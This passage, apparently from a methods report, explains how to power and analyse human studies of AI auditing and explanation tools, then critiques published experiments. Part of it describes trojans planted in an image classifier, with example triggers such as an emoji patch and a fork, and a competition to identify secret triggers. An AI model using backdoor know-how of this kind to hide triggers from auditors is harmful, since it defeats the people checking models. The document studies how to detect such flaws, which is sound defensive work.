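- The conclusion covers only the eight flaws in the study.

If d is the true gain and SE the standard error, the power is approximately

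power = Φ(d/SE − 1.96)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. With 24 auditors, the standard error is 12.2 points for a parallel-group study with one period each and 6.1 points for the crossover. For a gain of 10 points, the formula gives Φ(−1.14), or 13%, for the parallel-group study and Φ(−0.33), or 37%, for the crossover.

| True gain | Power, parallel-group, 24 auditors | Power, crossover, 24 auditors | Auditors for 80% power, parallel-group | Auditors for 80% power, crossover |
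|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 13% | 37% | 284 | 72 |
| 15 points | 23% | 69% | 126 | 32 |
| 20 points | 37% | 90% | 72 | 20 |

The planned crossover would probably miss the smallest benefit that matters, because it has 80% power only for gains of at least 17 points. The correlation is the least certain assumption. If it were 0.26, as in the trial of mental fatigue, detecting a 10-point gain would take 108 auditors instead of 72.

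The last assumption in the list matters even more. If the group wants to draw a conclusion about flaws in general, it has to account for how much the tool's effect varies from flaw to flaw. With the earlier values for that variation, the power to detect a 10-point gain drops from 37% to 19%, and with only eight flaws it can never exceed 29%. Reaching 80% would take about 120 auditors in ten teams, with eight different flaws for each team. Few groups could run a study that large, so most should acknowledge at the start that they can reliably detect only large benefits.

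### Simulating the study

The formula ignores dropouts, time limits and the fact that each answer is either right or wrong. Researchers can include all of these by inventing data many times and analyzing each invented study as if it were real:

1. Choose an average success rate without the tool and a gain, such as 40% and 10 points.
2. Invent the auditors. For each one, draw a level of skill and a personal benefit from the tool, both from bell curves.
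3. Invent the flaws. For each one, draw a difficulty and the amount by which the tool helps with it.
4. Assign the auditors to the four sequences and add a practice effect. In some versions, add carryover too.
5. Calculate each auditor's chance of finding each flaw, and use it to draw a hit or a miss at random.
6. Delete some results, in the way that real auditors might drop out.
7. Run exactly the analysis planned for the real data, and record whether the tool's effect is significant.
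8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80% power is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The group should also run the simulation with a tool that has no effect. If many more than 5% of those runs give a significant result, the planned analysis is faulty.

Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, give a tutorial with code in R, a free statistics language. The inputs to a power simulation should come from earlier data where possible. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) takes the variation between people and between items from its own fitted models. It then simulates studies with 12 to 96 participants and with 20, 40 or 90 items, which shows how much power each extra participant or item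 would add. An auditing group without such data can run the simulation with optimistic, middling and pessimistic sets of guesses.

### Why answers are not independent

A tempting shortcut is to count answers instead of people. If 24 auditors each examine eight models, the study produces 192 answers, 96 with the tool and 96 without. The standard formula for comparing two percentages then gives 81% power to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. The table compares this with the power when auditors and flaws are samples from larger populations:

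| Auditors, all examining the same eight flaws | Power if answers were independent | Power with auditors and flaws as samples |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 81% | 57% |
| 96 | Over 99% | 74% |

The shortcut overstates the power because 24 attempts at one flaw provide good evidence about that flaw but little about others. In a parallel-group study, differences in skill between auditors cause a similar problem, even if the conclusion covers only the flaws in the study. With four answers from each of 24 auditors, the shortcut gives 52% power for a 20-point gain, but the correct figure is 37%.

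A sample-size formula can work well if it includes both kinds of variation. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) derives such a formula for continuous outcomes, such as ratings. In simulations of 1,000 data sets at each of four noise levels, studies planned for 90% power had between 88% and 90% power.

### What published studies could detect

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) used existing data to plan their sample size in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*. They recruited 1,058 people online to guess people's ages from photographs. Some guessed alone, some saw a model's guess, and some also saw a heat map meant to show which parts of the photograph had influenced the model. The researchers calculated from other people's earlier guesses on the same collection of photographs that they needed 546 guesses per condition to detect a one-year difference in average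 error. They collected about 828 per condition and estimated their power at 93%.

Both numbers match a calculation that treats guesses as independent, with a standard deviation of about 5.9 years. But the 828 guesses came from about 83 people, who made ten each. The errors also varied more than planned. The confidence intervals for the averages imply a standard deviation of about 8 years, perhaps because the researchers sampled faces evenly across ages and errors tend to be larger for older faces. With that much variation, the power to detect a one-year difference between two conditions was closer to 70%, and the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons lowers it further.

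People guessing alone were off by 10.0 years on average. Those who saw the model's guess were off by 8.4, and those who also saw an accurate heat map were off by 8.0. The model's guess clearly helped. The heat map's extra benefit of 0.4 years has a confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.2, so the one-year benefit the study was designed to detect is still possible.

Dividing participants among many conditions can leave very few in each. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, criticize a test of CoCoX, a method that highlights what would have to change in an image for a model to classify it differently. The test with experts seems to have had 20 participants and ten conditions, or two experts per condition. Each expert judged five test images, so CoCoX's first place among experts is based on ten answers. If experts' scores varied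 as much as the auditors' do, the difference between two such groups would have a standard error of 30 points. Even if all ten methods were equally good, one would have come first. Delaney and colleagues estimate that such an experiment needs several hundred participants.

Very small samples are common in this field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants. Only six of those studies listed sample size as a limitation.

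In *PatchLens* (2026), Lincroft, Chan and colleagues show how to report a small study honestly. PatchLens is a website that lets people without technical training see and alter a language model's intermediate predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an existing interactive introduction to language models, and then gave everyone a 13-question test. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The difference was −1.22 (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34), and the study had 80% power only for differences of at least 2.20. Lincroft and colleagues therefore don't claim that either website teaches more, or that the two are equal. The sample was large enough to detect bigger differences, such as the number of people who wrote their own prompt from scratch, which was 21 of 32 with PatchLens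 and 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer.

### A model for the crossover

The half-difference formula works well for average scores. To use each answer separately and account for differences between flaws, the group needs a mixed-effects logistic regression. This is a model for yes-or-no outcomes that treats auditors and flaws as samples from larger populations. If p is the chance that a particular auditor finds a particular flaw, the model is

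log(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × tool + b2 × period + b3 × set + auditor + flaw + (auditor's tool effect + flaw's tool effect) × tool

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. "Tool" is 1 with the tool and 0 without it, "period" is 1 in the second period and 0 in the first, and "set" is 1 for set X and 0 for set Y. The four terms named after auditors and flaws are random effects. The software estimates how much each one varies and a value for each auditor and flaw.

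The output for the running example might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Term | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0, starting point | −0.85 | | A typical auditor has a 30% chance of finding a typical set Y flaw in the first period without the tool |
| b1, tool | 0.90 | 0.10 to 1.70 | The tool multiplies the odds by 2.5 |
| b2, period | 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.75 | The odds are 1.3 times higher in the second period, but practice may have no effect |
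| b3, set | 0.65 | −0.45 to 1.75 | Set X is probably easier |
| Auditor, standard deviation | 0.9 | | Auditors differ widely in skill |
| Flaw, standard deviation | 0.8 | | Flaws in the same set differ widely in difficulty |
| Auditor's tool effect, standard deviation | 0.4 | | Most auditors benefit by similar amounts |
| Flaw's tool effect, standard deviation | 0.8 | | The tool helps far more with some flaws than with others |

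With the tool, the log-odds for the typical auditor in the first row rise from −0.85 to 0.05, or from 30% to 51% as a probability. An auditor whose skill is one standard deviation above average does as well without the tool as the typical auditor does with it. To compare the result with the smallest benefit that matters, the group can use the software to predict each auditor's chance on each flaw with and without the tool, then average the differences to get the benefit in percentage points.

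The last row of the table may be the most useful to someone deciding whether to buy the tool. About 95% of flaws should have a tool effect within two standard deviations of 0.90, or between −0.7 and 2.5. An effect of −0.7 halves the odds, and an effect of 2.5 multiplies them by 12. With only eight flaws, this standard deviation is very uncertain, the usual confidence interval for the average tool effect is somewhat too narrow, and the software may fail to produce stable estimates. The group should write down in advance which term it will drop first if the estimates are unstable.

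Many researchers include the plain auditor and flaw terms but leave out the terms that let the tool's effect vary across auditors and flaws. Lincroft and colleagues did this with their 13 questions, hoping to generalize to other questions. The plain terms account for some questions being harder than others, but not for one website preparing people better for some questions. The difference between the websites was concentrated in a few topics, so an interval meant to cover other questions should probably be wider than theirs. However, a model with more random effects than the data support can lose power. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) uses the same simulated data to compare five models that differ only in their random effects. The auditing group can do the same with its own simulation before choosing a model.

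The model has no term for carryover because, with only two periods, researchers can't distinguish it from differences in skill between the groups. Dwan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to assume that carryover is negligible and to justify the assumption.

### What software engineers do with crossovers

Research on programmers is close to auditing and often uses crossover designs, so its common practices are a useful warning. In 2015, Vegas and colleagues published guidelines that recommended mixed-effects models for these experiments. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) found 67 crossover experiments in papers that cited these guidelines. The median experiment had 21 participants, mostly students.

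Researchers properly handled maturation, meaning practice or fatigue, in 35.8% of the experiments. They handled the possibility that one order of conditions is better than another in 38.8%, and modeled carryover in about 3%. No analysis included all the recommended terms. The numbers for the whole field are probably worse, since everyone in this sample had at least cited the guidelines.

The 3% is less damning than the other two figures, since Frattini and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes can only acknowledge carryover. Researchers have no such excuse for leaving out the period, because adjusting for it takes one extra term. Even when they vary the order, practice adds noise unless the analysis accounts for it, though some seemed to think that varying the order had already solved the problem.

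### Dropouts, unfinished tasks and exclusions

Many researchers discard every participant with a missing score. Li and colleagues found missing data in 62 reports of the glaucoma trials, and in 52 of them the researchers had discarded these participants. A mixed-effects model can instead use every available result, including those of an auditor who left after one period. This works if the auditor's results up to that point, together with the sequence, account for any link between leaving and the scores the auditor would have got later.

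That assumption fails if an auditor quits because the tool doesn't help them, so the group should also repeat the analysis with a pessimistic guess about the missing results. Suppose 21 auditors gain an average of 20 points and three others leave. If the group assumes those three would have gained nothing, the average falls to 17.5 points and the conclusion still holds. The group should also recruit extra people. If one in ten is likely to leave, it needs to start with 80 auditors to finish with 72.

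How an unfinished task is scored should depend on why it wasn't finished. If the participant runs out of time, the flaw counts as missed, because speed is part of what the study measures. If the server crashes, the result is treated as missing data. Analyzing only finished tasks would overstate the benefit of a tool that makes people accurate but so slow that they never reach the later models.

Exclusions can change a result even when they are justified. Lincroft and colleagues removed six people. Four had changed their answers to the screening questions until they qualified, one had received both assignments, and one had rushed through the final survey. Including these six people reduces the difference between the websites from 1.22 questions to 0.54. The researchers report both figures, as everyone should.

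Testing several outcomes raises the chance that a useless tool will appear to work. With five independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The simplest solution is to name one primary outcome in advance, such as the number of flaws correctly described, and treat the rest as secondary. If success on either of two outcomes would count as success for the tool, researchers can test each at the 2.5% level, which requires about a fifth more auditors for the same statistical power. No correction is needed if the tool has to succeed on both, for example by raising hits and keeping false alarms below a limit.

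### What a non-significant result means

Suppose the 24 auditors in the crossover find 6 points more with the tool. With a standard error of 6.1, the p-value is 0.33 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 18 points. The data are compatible with no benefit, but also with a gain of 18 points, almost twice what would justify the tool's price, so they aren't enough to conclude that the tool doesn't work.

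*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) found no effect of ChatGPT on whether students' specifications were correct. The researchers noted that their groups were too small to detect a small effect, and they ran the study twice to check whether the pattern repeated. Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect would not have helped, because that calculation only restates the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05, for example, always gives a power of about 50%.

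The confidence interval is much more informative when researchers compare it with the smallest benefit that matters. If that is 10 points, five results might look like this:

| 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 12 to 28 points | The tool gives a worthwhile benefit |
| 3 to 27 points | The tool helps, but perhaps too little to be worthwhile |
| −6 to 18 points | The tool could be harmful, useless or worthwhile |
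| −5 to 7 points | Any benefit is too small to be worthwhile |
| 1 to 7 points | The tool helps, but too little to be worthwhile |

The last result is a reason not to buy the tool, even though it is statistically significant. The PatchLens result is not significant, but if the smallest advantage worth having were one question out of 13, the upper limit of 0.34 would exclude it. That conclusion is fragile, because including the six excluded people raises the upper limit to 0.99.

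The age-guessing experiment shows how easily readers can overinterpret a null result. Showing some participants randomly generated heat maps did not significantly reduce their trust in the model, measured by how closely they followed its guesses. But the confidence interval allowed for guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's, a difference that Chu and colleagues call sizable.

### Testing for equivalence

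Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a tool makes no important difference. Unlike the usual test, it starts from the assumption that the difference is important and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests. For the auditing study, one tests whether the effect is above −10 points and the other whether it is below 10 points.

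Suppose a crossover with 80 auditors gives an estimate of 1 point with a standard error of 3.35:

(1 + 10)/3.35 = 3.28, so p = 0.0005

(10 − 1)/3.35 = 2.69, so p = 0.004

Both p-values are below 0.05, so the group can conclude that the effect lies between −10 and 10 points. The 90% confidence interval, −4.5 to 6.5 points, leads to the same conclusion because it lies entirely within those limits. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level. If the group only wants to know whether it can rule out a worthwhile benefit, the second test is enough.

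With 24 auditors, the 90% interval extends 10.1 points on either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would fail the equivalence test, so a study of that size can never show that the tool makes no important difference. If the true effect is zero, the study needs about 80 auditors for an 80% chance of passing. The researchers must also set the equivalence limits before seeing the data, because anyone can make a result pass by widening them.

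### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study that does find a significant effect has usually overestimated it. In the crossover with 24 auditors, an estimate has to reach 12 points to be significant. If the true gain is 10 points, every significant estimate in the tool's favor is therefore too large. The table shows the average for each kind of study, still assuming a true gain of 10 points:

| Study | Power | Smallest significant gain | Average significant gain |
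|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel-group, 24 auditors | 13% | 24 points | 30 points |
| Crossover, 24 auditors | 37% | 12 points | 16 points |
| Crossover, 72 auditors | 81% | 7 points | 11 points |

The estimates from each study are correct on average, but journals, readers and tool builders all tend to select the statistically significant ones, which exaggerate the effect. In a simulation in the textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?*, the averages of small samples vary a lot from one sample to the next and become more stable at about 80 participants per group.

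Exaggerated estimates also lead to later studies that are too small. A team planning a crossover study to detect the published 30-point gain would calculate that eight auditors are enough. If the true gain is 10 points, that study would have only about 16% power. The team will probably find nothing significant and may wrongly conclude that the tool fails in its setting. This is another reason to plan around the smallest benefit that matters instead of a published estimate.

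### What to register and what to report

Registering a study means placing a dated plan in a public archive before collecting the data. Readers can then see which outcome was primary and which exclusions the researchers had planned. The plan should also state when recruitment will stop. If the group tested the results each time another fifth of its auditors had finished, and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05, a useless tool would have about a 14% chance of producing a statistically significant result instead of 5%.

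Most of the CONSORT standards that Dwan and colleagues wrote for crossover trials transfer to auditing. The table combines them with what a study of a flaw-finding tool needs in addition:

| | Register beforehand | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The reason for using a crossover, the sequences, any gap between periods, and why carryover should be small | Any departure from the plan, with the reason |
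| Participants | The smallest benefit that matters, the assumed correlation, the sample size and the stopping rule | How many people started, finished and entered the analysis, for each sequence and period |
| Tasks | The flaws, how the group planted them, the task sets and the time limits | How often auditors found each flaw with and without the tool |
| Outcomes | The primary outcome and the scoring rules | Every registered outcome, including disappointing ones |
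| Analysis | The full model, the rules for exclusions and missing data, and any equivalence limits | The tool's effect with a confidence interval, the average for each condition in each period, and the correlation between people's two scores |

For yes-or-no outcomes, Dwan and colleagues also recommend reporting paired results. In an audit with one model per period, these are the numbers of auditors who succeeded in both conditions, only with the tool, only without it, and in neither. Separate success percentages for the two conditions don't show these counts, which later researchers need to combine studies or plan new ones.

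Published reports of crossover trials often lack information about participant flow and paired results. Of the 83 glaucoma reports that Li and colleagues examined, only two included a diagram of how participants moved through the trial, and 60 presented the results as if different people had received each treatment. Only 19 gave a standard error or confidence interval that accounted for the pairing.

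The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which covers randomized trials in general, has 30 items and a new section on open science. For an auditing study, the most valuable thing to share is a file with one row per answer, listing the auditor, flaw, condition, period and result. Other groups could use it to estimate how much a tool's benefit varies between flaws, which they now mostly have to guess. Only 12 of the 48 software-engineering papers that Frattini and colleagues reviewed had a properly archived data set.

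## Studies of explanation tools

Most experiments on whether explanations help people find flaws date from 2019 to 2024. They tested older tools on models that classify images or rows of data. They are still worth reading closely because the newer tests of interpretability tools described earlier mostly used AI agents instead of people.

### SHAP explanations for checking alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the invented auditing study. An alert is a positive prediction, such as a bank's model flagging a payment as fraud, and someone has to decide whether the model is right. Participants in every condition saw the details of the case and the model's confidence score. In one condition they also saw SHAP values, which score each input's contribution to the prediction. The comparison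 therefore isolates the effect of adding the explanation to the model's answer.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates checked a model that used five facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students judged the same ten alerts twice, first without SHAP and then with it. Their accuracy went from 59% to 61% (p = 0.35). An equivalence test with limits of 5 percentage points was significant. Its test statistics imply a difference of 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.1 to 3.5.

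This is good evidence that SHAP made little difference, but the design is weak. Using the same alerts with and without SHAP keeps their difficulty equal, but people always saw the SHAP version second. They may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, which would hide a benefit of SHAP. They may also have done better simply because they saw each alert twice, which would make SHAP look more helpful than it was.

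The equivalence test also treated 978 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from about 100 people and ten alerts. The conclusion is fairly safe for these ten alerts, because the standard error could almost double before the result failed at the usual 5% level. It is less safe for alerts in general, because the test would no longer show equivalence if SHAP's effect varied between alerts with a standard deviation of more than about 6 points.

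A separate round measured mental effort, but it confounded the tool with the task set, because everyone rated five alerts without SHAP and five different ones with it. The ratings averaged 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it on a nine-point scale. Two of the five SHAP alerts had taken significantly less effort than the others, and the researchers removed them from the comparison. That was sensible if the two alerts were simply easy, but it removed SHAP's benefit if SHAP was the reason they took less effort. Nobody saw those alerts without SHAP, so the researchers couldn't tell whether SHAP had made them easier.

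The second experiment was a crossover that avoids these problems. The 57 participants were mainly graduate and PhD students who knew the basics of SHAP. They checked a model that used 13 facts about a student to predict whether the student would pass mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups:

| Group | Alerts in set A | Alerts in set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With SHAP | Without SHAP |
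| 2 | Without SHAP | With SHAP |

Every alert appears in both conditions, and nobody sees an alert twice. If both groups worked through the sets in the same order, the effects of practice and difficulty cancel out, as they do in the two-sequence version of the auditing study.

In a logistic regression with random effects for people and alerts, the estimated effect of SHAP on the log-odds of a correct answer was 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to 0.96, p = 0.76). If people judge 60% of alerts correctly without SHAP, that interval corresponds to anywhere from 42% to 80% with it, so the result was nearly uninformative despite the better design.

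The choice of statistical model may have widened the interval. The researchers expected SHAP to help more when its values matched people's intuitions, so they included an interaction between SHAP and a measure of that match. As a result, the 0.12 applies only to alerts where that measure is zero. An average effect over all the alerts would probably have had a narrower interval.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that SHAP had a small effect, not that they had too little data. They base this conclusion entirely on the first experiment.

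SHAP did change what people thought about. For one alert, 11 of 29 people who saw the SHAP values mentioned the student's absences in their written reasons, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't see them. The researchers found similar shifts in five of 14 alerts. A likely reason accuracy didn't improve is that SHAP shows what drove the model's prediction, and a model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible.

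### Defective models and unknown spurious correlations

Checking single predictions is different from deciding whether a whole model is defective. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested the second task with 54 people. The explanations were feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input mattered. A review published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, lists four kinds of defect in the paper:

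- The model relied on a spurious correlation.
- Some training examples had the wrong labels.
- The researchers had reset part of the model to its untrained state.
- The test images came from a different source than the training images.

People decided whether a model was defective mainly from its predictions, even when they could also see the attributions. This is a reasonable strategy when a model makes obvious mistakes. But defects that cause obvious mistakes are a poor test of an explanation, because it can add little to what the predictions already show.

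Spurious correlations are a better test. A model trained on X-rays might learn to recognize the tag that one hospital puts on its images, because that hospital has sicker patients. As long as the tag is there, the predictions look fine. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) built image datasets that made models rely on signals they had chosen. They randomly assigned practitioners to two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. They conclude that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible signal if the practitioner already knows what the signal is. In a separate test without people, none of the methods they tried could conclusively detect reliance on an unknown signal.

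Comparing the two groups measures the value of the hint, which may be much larger than the value of the explanation. Suppose that everyone gets an explanation, and the problem is detected by 80% of people who know about the hospital tag and 30% of people who don't. If 70% of the informed people could have detected it without the explanation, by covering the tag and watching the prediction change, the explanation added only 10 percentage points for that group. To measure both effects, a study needs four groups: informed and uninformed people, each with and without explanations.

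Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions can point to a spurious signal even when the model doesn't rely on it. Someone who has heard about hospital tags might then "find" the problem in a sound model. Because hints may cause such false alarms, an experiment that uses them needs to include sound models too.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to score how well any method does this. A good score would show that the explanations contain a sign of the spurious correlation. People might still overlook that sign, so the reply doesn't overturn the finding about practitioners.

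### A heat map that gives away the answer

Researchers can test whether people would notice such a sign by giving them an explanation that contains the answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) did this with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that affected a model's output. The study used two real methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, and an artificial "oracle" drawn according to simple rules.

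In the main task, participants compared two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one of them on wrongly labeled images, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. After studying 32 examples, participants answered 15 questions about which model would do better, most of them about single images. The oracle's highlighting always differed between the two models in a way that indicated the right choice. Some people saw the maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the questions too:

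| Explanation | Maps with examples only | Maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People with no maps scored 67.8%. None of the six differences from that score was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The same was true in a second task, where people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. In that task, the oracle raised accuracy from 56.9% to 68.1%.

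The researchers were surprised that even the oracle didn't help significantly, but the study was too small to conclude that it didn't help. It had 42 participants, about six in each of seven groups. The confidence intervals match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even by these intervals, the oracle's benefit could be anywhere from −5 to 21 points in the first task and from −5 to 27 in the second. The study could therefore have missed large improvements, not only the very small ones that Im and colleagues acknowledge it could have missed.

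Anyone who had worked out the oracle's rules could have answered nearly every question about single images in the first task, yet people averaged 75.6% overall. So most of them didn't work out the rules, even though the answer was on the screen.

Judging by the written answers, concentrating on single maps may have kept people from noticing simple patterns. Of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples, 7 said they had matched new images to similar examples. Of the 18 who also saw maps with the questions, only 1 said this, and several just described reading each map. In the blurring task, the model's "no train or bus" answers didn't change when the image was blurred. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with 3 of the 24 who had real saliency maps. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for that difference, though nobody had planned the comparison.

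The paper's summary says that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately. That holds for the oracle in the first task, where 5 of 12 people noticed that one model reacted to cars, compared with 1 of 6 without maps. In the blurring task, explanations made people's descriptions less accurate.

### Trojans in an image classifier

The largest of these experiments used planted flaws. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, put 12 trojans into a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A trojan is a planted rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. There were four of each type:

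- **Patches** are small pictures pasted into an image. A smiley emoji made the model answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles** change the look of the whole image. A jaguar-fur style made it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog.
- **Natural features** are ordinary objects. A fork anywhere in the photograph made it answer "cicada".

The study tested nine feature synthesis methods, which search for images that push a model toward a chosen answer. Unlike attribution methods, they don't need an example of the trigger. The researchers recruited 1,000 people and divided them among ten surveys, one for each method and one that combined all nine. For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures produced by the method and chose which of eight possible triggers the pictures resembled.

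With the best single method, people identified the right trigger 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The usual correction for guessing lowers this to about 42%.

Scores differed sharply between types of trojan. None of the methods worked in general for style trojans. If people merely guessed on those four, an overall score of 49% would mean about 67% on the other eight, so the overall score probably understates how useful the best pictures were for patches and objects.

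The design compares the methods fairly. Each person took only one survey, so nothing could carry over from one survey to another, and every method faced the same 12 trojans. It is less clear how much any method helped compared with having no tool, because the only baseline was random guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that people forced to interpret useless pictures may not guess evenly among the answers. They suspect the noise from one method, TABOR, happened to look more like some correct answers than like the alternatives. A group that saw pictures made from a model without trojans would have provided a real baseline.

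The survey also left out most steps of an audit. Participants never queried a model or decided whether it had a flaw. Every question was about a real trojan, and the researchers had already chosen the category to investigate. The results show whether people can recognize a trigger in the tool's output, which is necessary for finding the flaw but not enough.

The small number of trojans also limits how precisely the study can estimate a method's average success. With 100 people per survey, the standard error for one method on one trojan is at most 5 percentage points. But if a method's success rate varied between trojans with a standard deviation of 30 points, using 12 trojans to estimate its average for trojans in general would give a standard error of 30/√12, or almost 9 points, however many people took part.

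### The competition that followed

The 49% became the record to beat in a public competition with a $4,000 prize, according to the organizers' web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the four featured entries beat it. The winning team, led by Yun, had improved one of the methods from the 2023 study. The organizers tested the entries on the same 12 trojans in the same eight-option format, so the new record has the same limits as the old one. The contestants also knew the 12 triggers while developing their methods, which could have led them to favor settings that happened to work on those triggers.

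A second challenge in the competition used neither a list of options nor known answers. The model contained four more trojans with secret triggers, and teams could use any method to identify the triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five teams named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon, for a total of 15 correct answers out of 20. Chance can't explain this result, because a team guessing at random would have had to pick the right object out of thousands.

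The participants were experts using tools they had built or chosen themselves, and no team had to work without a tool, so the challenge doesn't show how much the tools added. Teams could also compare the trojaned model with a clean one, which auditors can rarely do, and both teams that found all four triggers did this. One team's method, TextCAVs, ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned model was to them than an ordinary model trained on the same kind of images. Such a comparison would miss a flaw from the original training if both models had it.

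### Errors that nobody planted

Natural errors are harder to study because researchers don't know in advance what they are. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) addressed this by letting people propose flaws and then testing whether each one was real.

The tools were two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which search for groups of similar images, called slices, on which a model makes many mistakes. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in photographs, without planting any flaws in it. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices and wrote down what kind of image they thought the model had trouble with, such as broccoli on pizza. Four slices came from each algorithm, and the other four were random collections of the model's errors, which a developer without a tool might look at.

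The researchers then collected other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. 35% of descriptions were correct with random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was significant (p < 0.001).

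The study is small, but it has the most careful design of this group. Participants went through the three conditions in random order without knowing which was which. Each person saw a different type of object in each condition, and across participants every condition covered the same five types. Three people described each slice, so their answers aren't independent. But even if each of the 20 slices per condition is counted as one observation, Domino's 38-point advantage is still about 2.6 standard errors.

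A more serious problem is that the researchers dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find enough matching images. The published percentages are consistent with 18 correct descriptions out of 51 for random errors, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 32 out of 44 for Domino, which suggests that more descriptions were dropped for each algorithm than for random errors. Counting every dropped description as wrong gives 30% for random errors, 33% for PlaneSpot and 53% for Domino. Domino still has a clear lead, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors nearly disappears.

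Participants found the slices from both algorithms much easier to describe than random errors, but this ease didn't mean their descriptions were accurate. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of algorithm-made slices (61%). The algorithms select images that the model gets wrong, so a slice can include ten snowy photographs the model got wrong and leave out a hundred it got right. All three descriptions of a slice meant the same thing only a quarter of the time.

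The method measures how often a reported flaw is real. It can't show how many of the model's flaws people missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

### How people use the tools they are given

Many explanation tools are meant for data scientists. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 of them use either SHAP or a GAM, a type of model that can be drawn as one curve per input. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, which produced a spike at that age.

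The 11 participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked a question about each one and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding it. Four people noticed the problem with the ages. One who didn't said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that the same employer appeared under several names.

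These interviews show that people can miss problems even with a tool. Nobody worked without one, so the interviews can't show whether the tool made people less careful.

A follow-up survey of 197 people had a better comparison. The researchers showed a random half of them explanations with the labels reversed, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model. About two-thirds of all participants gave a high rating for readiness.

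With almost 100 people in each half, the survey had 80% power to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest drop in willingness to use the model. The finding that nonsensical explanations don't put most people off is still well supported. To support their broader claim about over-trust, Kaur and colleagues would have needed a group that saw no explanation.

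How people use an explanation may matter as much as the explanation itself. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked 65 experienced gamers without AI training to find ten bugs in an AI that plays a strategy game. The bugs arose naturally, though the researchers exaggerated some to make them noticeable. All participants saw the same diagram of the moves the AI had considered and the outcomes it predicted. A randomly chosen half also followed a review procedure adapted from US Army debriefings, which required them to say what the AI did, why it did it, and what they would change, and to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

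People with the procedure earned 23% of the available credit for finding bugs, compared with 8% for the others (p < 0.0001). They made about twice as many reports (13.2 versus 6.3), but that doesn't fully explain their higher score, because a larger share of their reports were real bugs (18% versus 12%, p = 0.046). The paper's claim that they were "almost six times as likely" to find a bug is based on an odds ratio. Their average score was about three times as high.

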